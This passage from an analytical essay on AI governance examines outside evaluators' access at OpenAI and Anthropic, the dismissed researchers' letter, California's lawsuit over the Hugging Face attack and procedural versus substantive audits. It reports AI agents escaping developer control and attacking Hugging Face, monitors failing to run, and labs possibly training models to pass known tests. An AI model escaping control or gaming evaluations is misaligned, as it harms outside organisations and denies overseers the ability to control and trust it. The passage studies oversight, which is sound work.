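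The first phase does not deliver what Altman promised, although OpenAI could still deliver it later. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a study of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is much closer to what a safety council does. OpenAI presents the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. He welcomes the assessments but worries that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger promise.

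Access to Slack messages will probably remain the hardest point to settle. People on duty often voice doubts in messages but not in formal reports, so an assessor who can't read the messages may miss a warning. But Slack also contains legal advice, personal matters and trade secrets. A workable compromise would let assessors request messages by subject and period, such as all those about one evaluation in June, and have somebody outside the research department run the search.

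Anthropic should face the same questions. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect two months before its pledge and does not provide for embedded evaluators. A reviewer under that policy would have less access than Apollo or Transluce, but more freedom to publish. To show that it has kept its pledge, Anthropic would have to publish the terms it has since agreed with outside evaluators, including which code, messages and employees they have access to.

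### The dismissed employees' letter

In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, three safety researchers wrote to the company's board safety committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases program, and Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had worked on alignment evaluations.

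thezvi describes the ostensible reason for the dismissals as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. If the three did share confidential material without permission, OpenAI had a serious reason to act. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and a company that can't trust its staff to follow the limits may give evaluators less access. OpenAI might also be unable to describe individual cases fully without breaching an employee's privacy or harming its position in a legal dispute.

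In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny doing anything wrong. Korbak says that OpenAI was still writing its rules during an unprecedented investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

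OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about new model designs to The Information. They also mention rumors about a shared board-level memo, but say nobody at OpenAI ever raised that allegation with them.

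Outsiders can't settle these disputes from one side's letter, but records could settle many of them, because Balesni's approvals, Wang's request to IT and the time of her report should all have left traces. The letter's main complaint is that conduct that seemed normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next, and that nobody still at the company knows what is allowed. It doesn't allege that OpenAI dismissed the three for raising a safety concern.

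That uncertainty can reduce the evidence that outsiders receive, even if the dismissals were justified. In the Hugging Face case, METR's first set of transcripts missed most of the relevant activity, and METR needed OpenAI's help to get a broader set. An employee who fears dismissal might wait for written approval before sending the second set, or decide that the first is enough. METR would then know less about the attack, even though nobody had told the employee to withhold anything.

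OpenAI gives staff the right to report to government agencies, but that right probably wouldn't protect this kind of sharing, since METR is not a government agency. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. The company's November protocols include rules on discussions between assessors and employees, which should make it clearer what is allowed. But thezvi reports that all three see the new structure as a way for OpenAI to keep evidence hidden.

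A council should have written rules before the first assessor arrives. The rules should list the records a staff contact can share immediately and name someone who must decide on any other request within, say, one working day. The contact should log what was sent, when and to whom. If the company later wants to dismiss someone for sharing safety evidence with an approved assessor, the board safety committee should see that log first.

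### Official demands for records

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. On 16 November he sued the company and its foundation. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

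The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office claims OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

OpenAI gives a different account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He pointed to its technical report, the separate independent report and the notices it sent to affected organizations. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. He also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

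Both accounts could be partly true. A company can publish far more than its competitors and still refuse to hand over the internal messages an investigator wants. Some refusals may also be legitimate, because a subpoena can be too broad or ask for privileged material. Without seeing the subpoena and OpenAI's full response, outsiders can't tell how much the company withheld or why. A lab can prepare for such disputes by logging every official request, the records it sent, the records it withheld and the reason for each refusal.

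The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. These broad laws may let the state avoid an argument over whether the attack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta also wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

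No court has yet tested the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask for documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can rule on OpenAI's objections. How the company discovered its role needs checking. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, its own staff found the link on 20 July and told Hugging Face, four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. The state may be referring to that announcement, and messages from those four days would show what OpenAI knew.

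The lawsuit also shows the limits of negotiated access. In the 2025 restructuring, California won regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, where officials could ask questions. Less than a year later, it still resorted to a subpoena, which gave it a legal basis for demanding the records behind the answers.

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand if a company resists. It generally keeps what it receives confidential while it investigates. The European Commission must protect trade secrets when it uses its powers under the AI Act. An inquiry by either body can therefore run for a long time before the public sees any evidence.

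A US Senate committee can subpoena records and publish much of what it obtains. A letter from individual members of Congress, like the one to Anthropic about its evaluation runs, can't compel a company to hand over records. It can still be useful, because members can publish their questions and let everyone see which ones the company answers.

### Procedural audits and substantive reviews

A procedural audit checks whether a company followed its own rules, while a substantive review checks whether it reached the right conclusion about the risk. Anthropic's yearly check is procedural. Apollo, METR and Transluce will do substantive reviews of selected subjects at OpenAI, but thezvi points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The Illinois audit should cover part of that gap from 2028.

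Researchers have begun to define what a good audit requires. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the work of AVERI, an auditing organization that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding paper, "Frontier AI Auditing", which has 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. The levels are useful because a company can call almost anything an audit, and readers need to know whether the auditor spent a week with policy documents or months with the systems.

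The table applies the two methods to failures like those at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

| Failure | Procedural audit | Substantive review |
|---|---|---|
| A launch goes ahead without approval, as with Microsoft's Bing test in India | Should find it, given a complete list of launches | Could miss it, especially if the model was safe |
| Testers use weak methods, as in some of Anthropic's 2024 evaluations | Likely to miss it unless a rule requires better ones | Should find it, given the transcripts and settings |
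| Monitors don't run, as in the evaluations before the Hugging Face attack | Finds it only by checking the working system as well as the policy | Finds it by testing the monitor in actual use, but could miss it by studying only its design |
| The company writes an easy standard after seeing the result | Likely to pass the company for meeting it | Can challenge the standard |
| Staff miss a deadline for a safeguard after release | Should find the overdue condition | Likely to miss it if the review ended at release |
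| An employee leaves a warning out of the evidence file | Could miss it if every required form is present | Could miss it without access to staff or messages |
| A serious incident happens during a partner's tests | Misses it if the rules don't cover partners | Misses it if the agreement excludes the partner's records |

A procedural auditor can also miss a breach by checking too few cases. Suppose a lab makes 40 release decisions in a year, two of them without valid approval, and the auditor examines ten at random. The chance of missing both is:

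30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 0.56

With so few decisions, the auditor should check the approval for all 40. Sampling makes more sense for slower work, such as rereading transcripts.

A lab that learns a substantive reviewer's test questions could train its next model to pass. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, William Isaac, Sol Messing and Kristian Lum, on a method that keeps an evaluator's prompts hidden from Google. The researchers think the method will matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. It can't show whether the company's staff ignored the result.

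The two kinds of check would work better together. The procedural auditor could pick three decisions at random and pass the complete files to the substantive reviewer, so the company couldn't steer the reviewer toward its most careful work. The reviewer would need the transcripts, access to the saved model, and time with any council member who had dissented.
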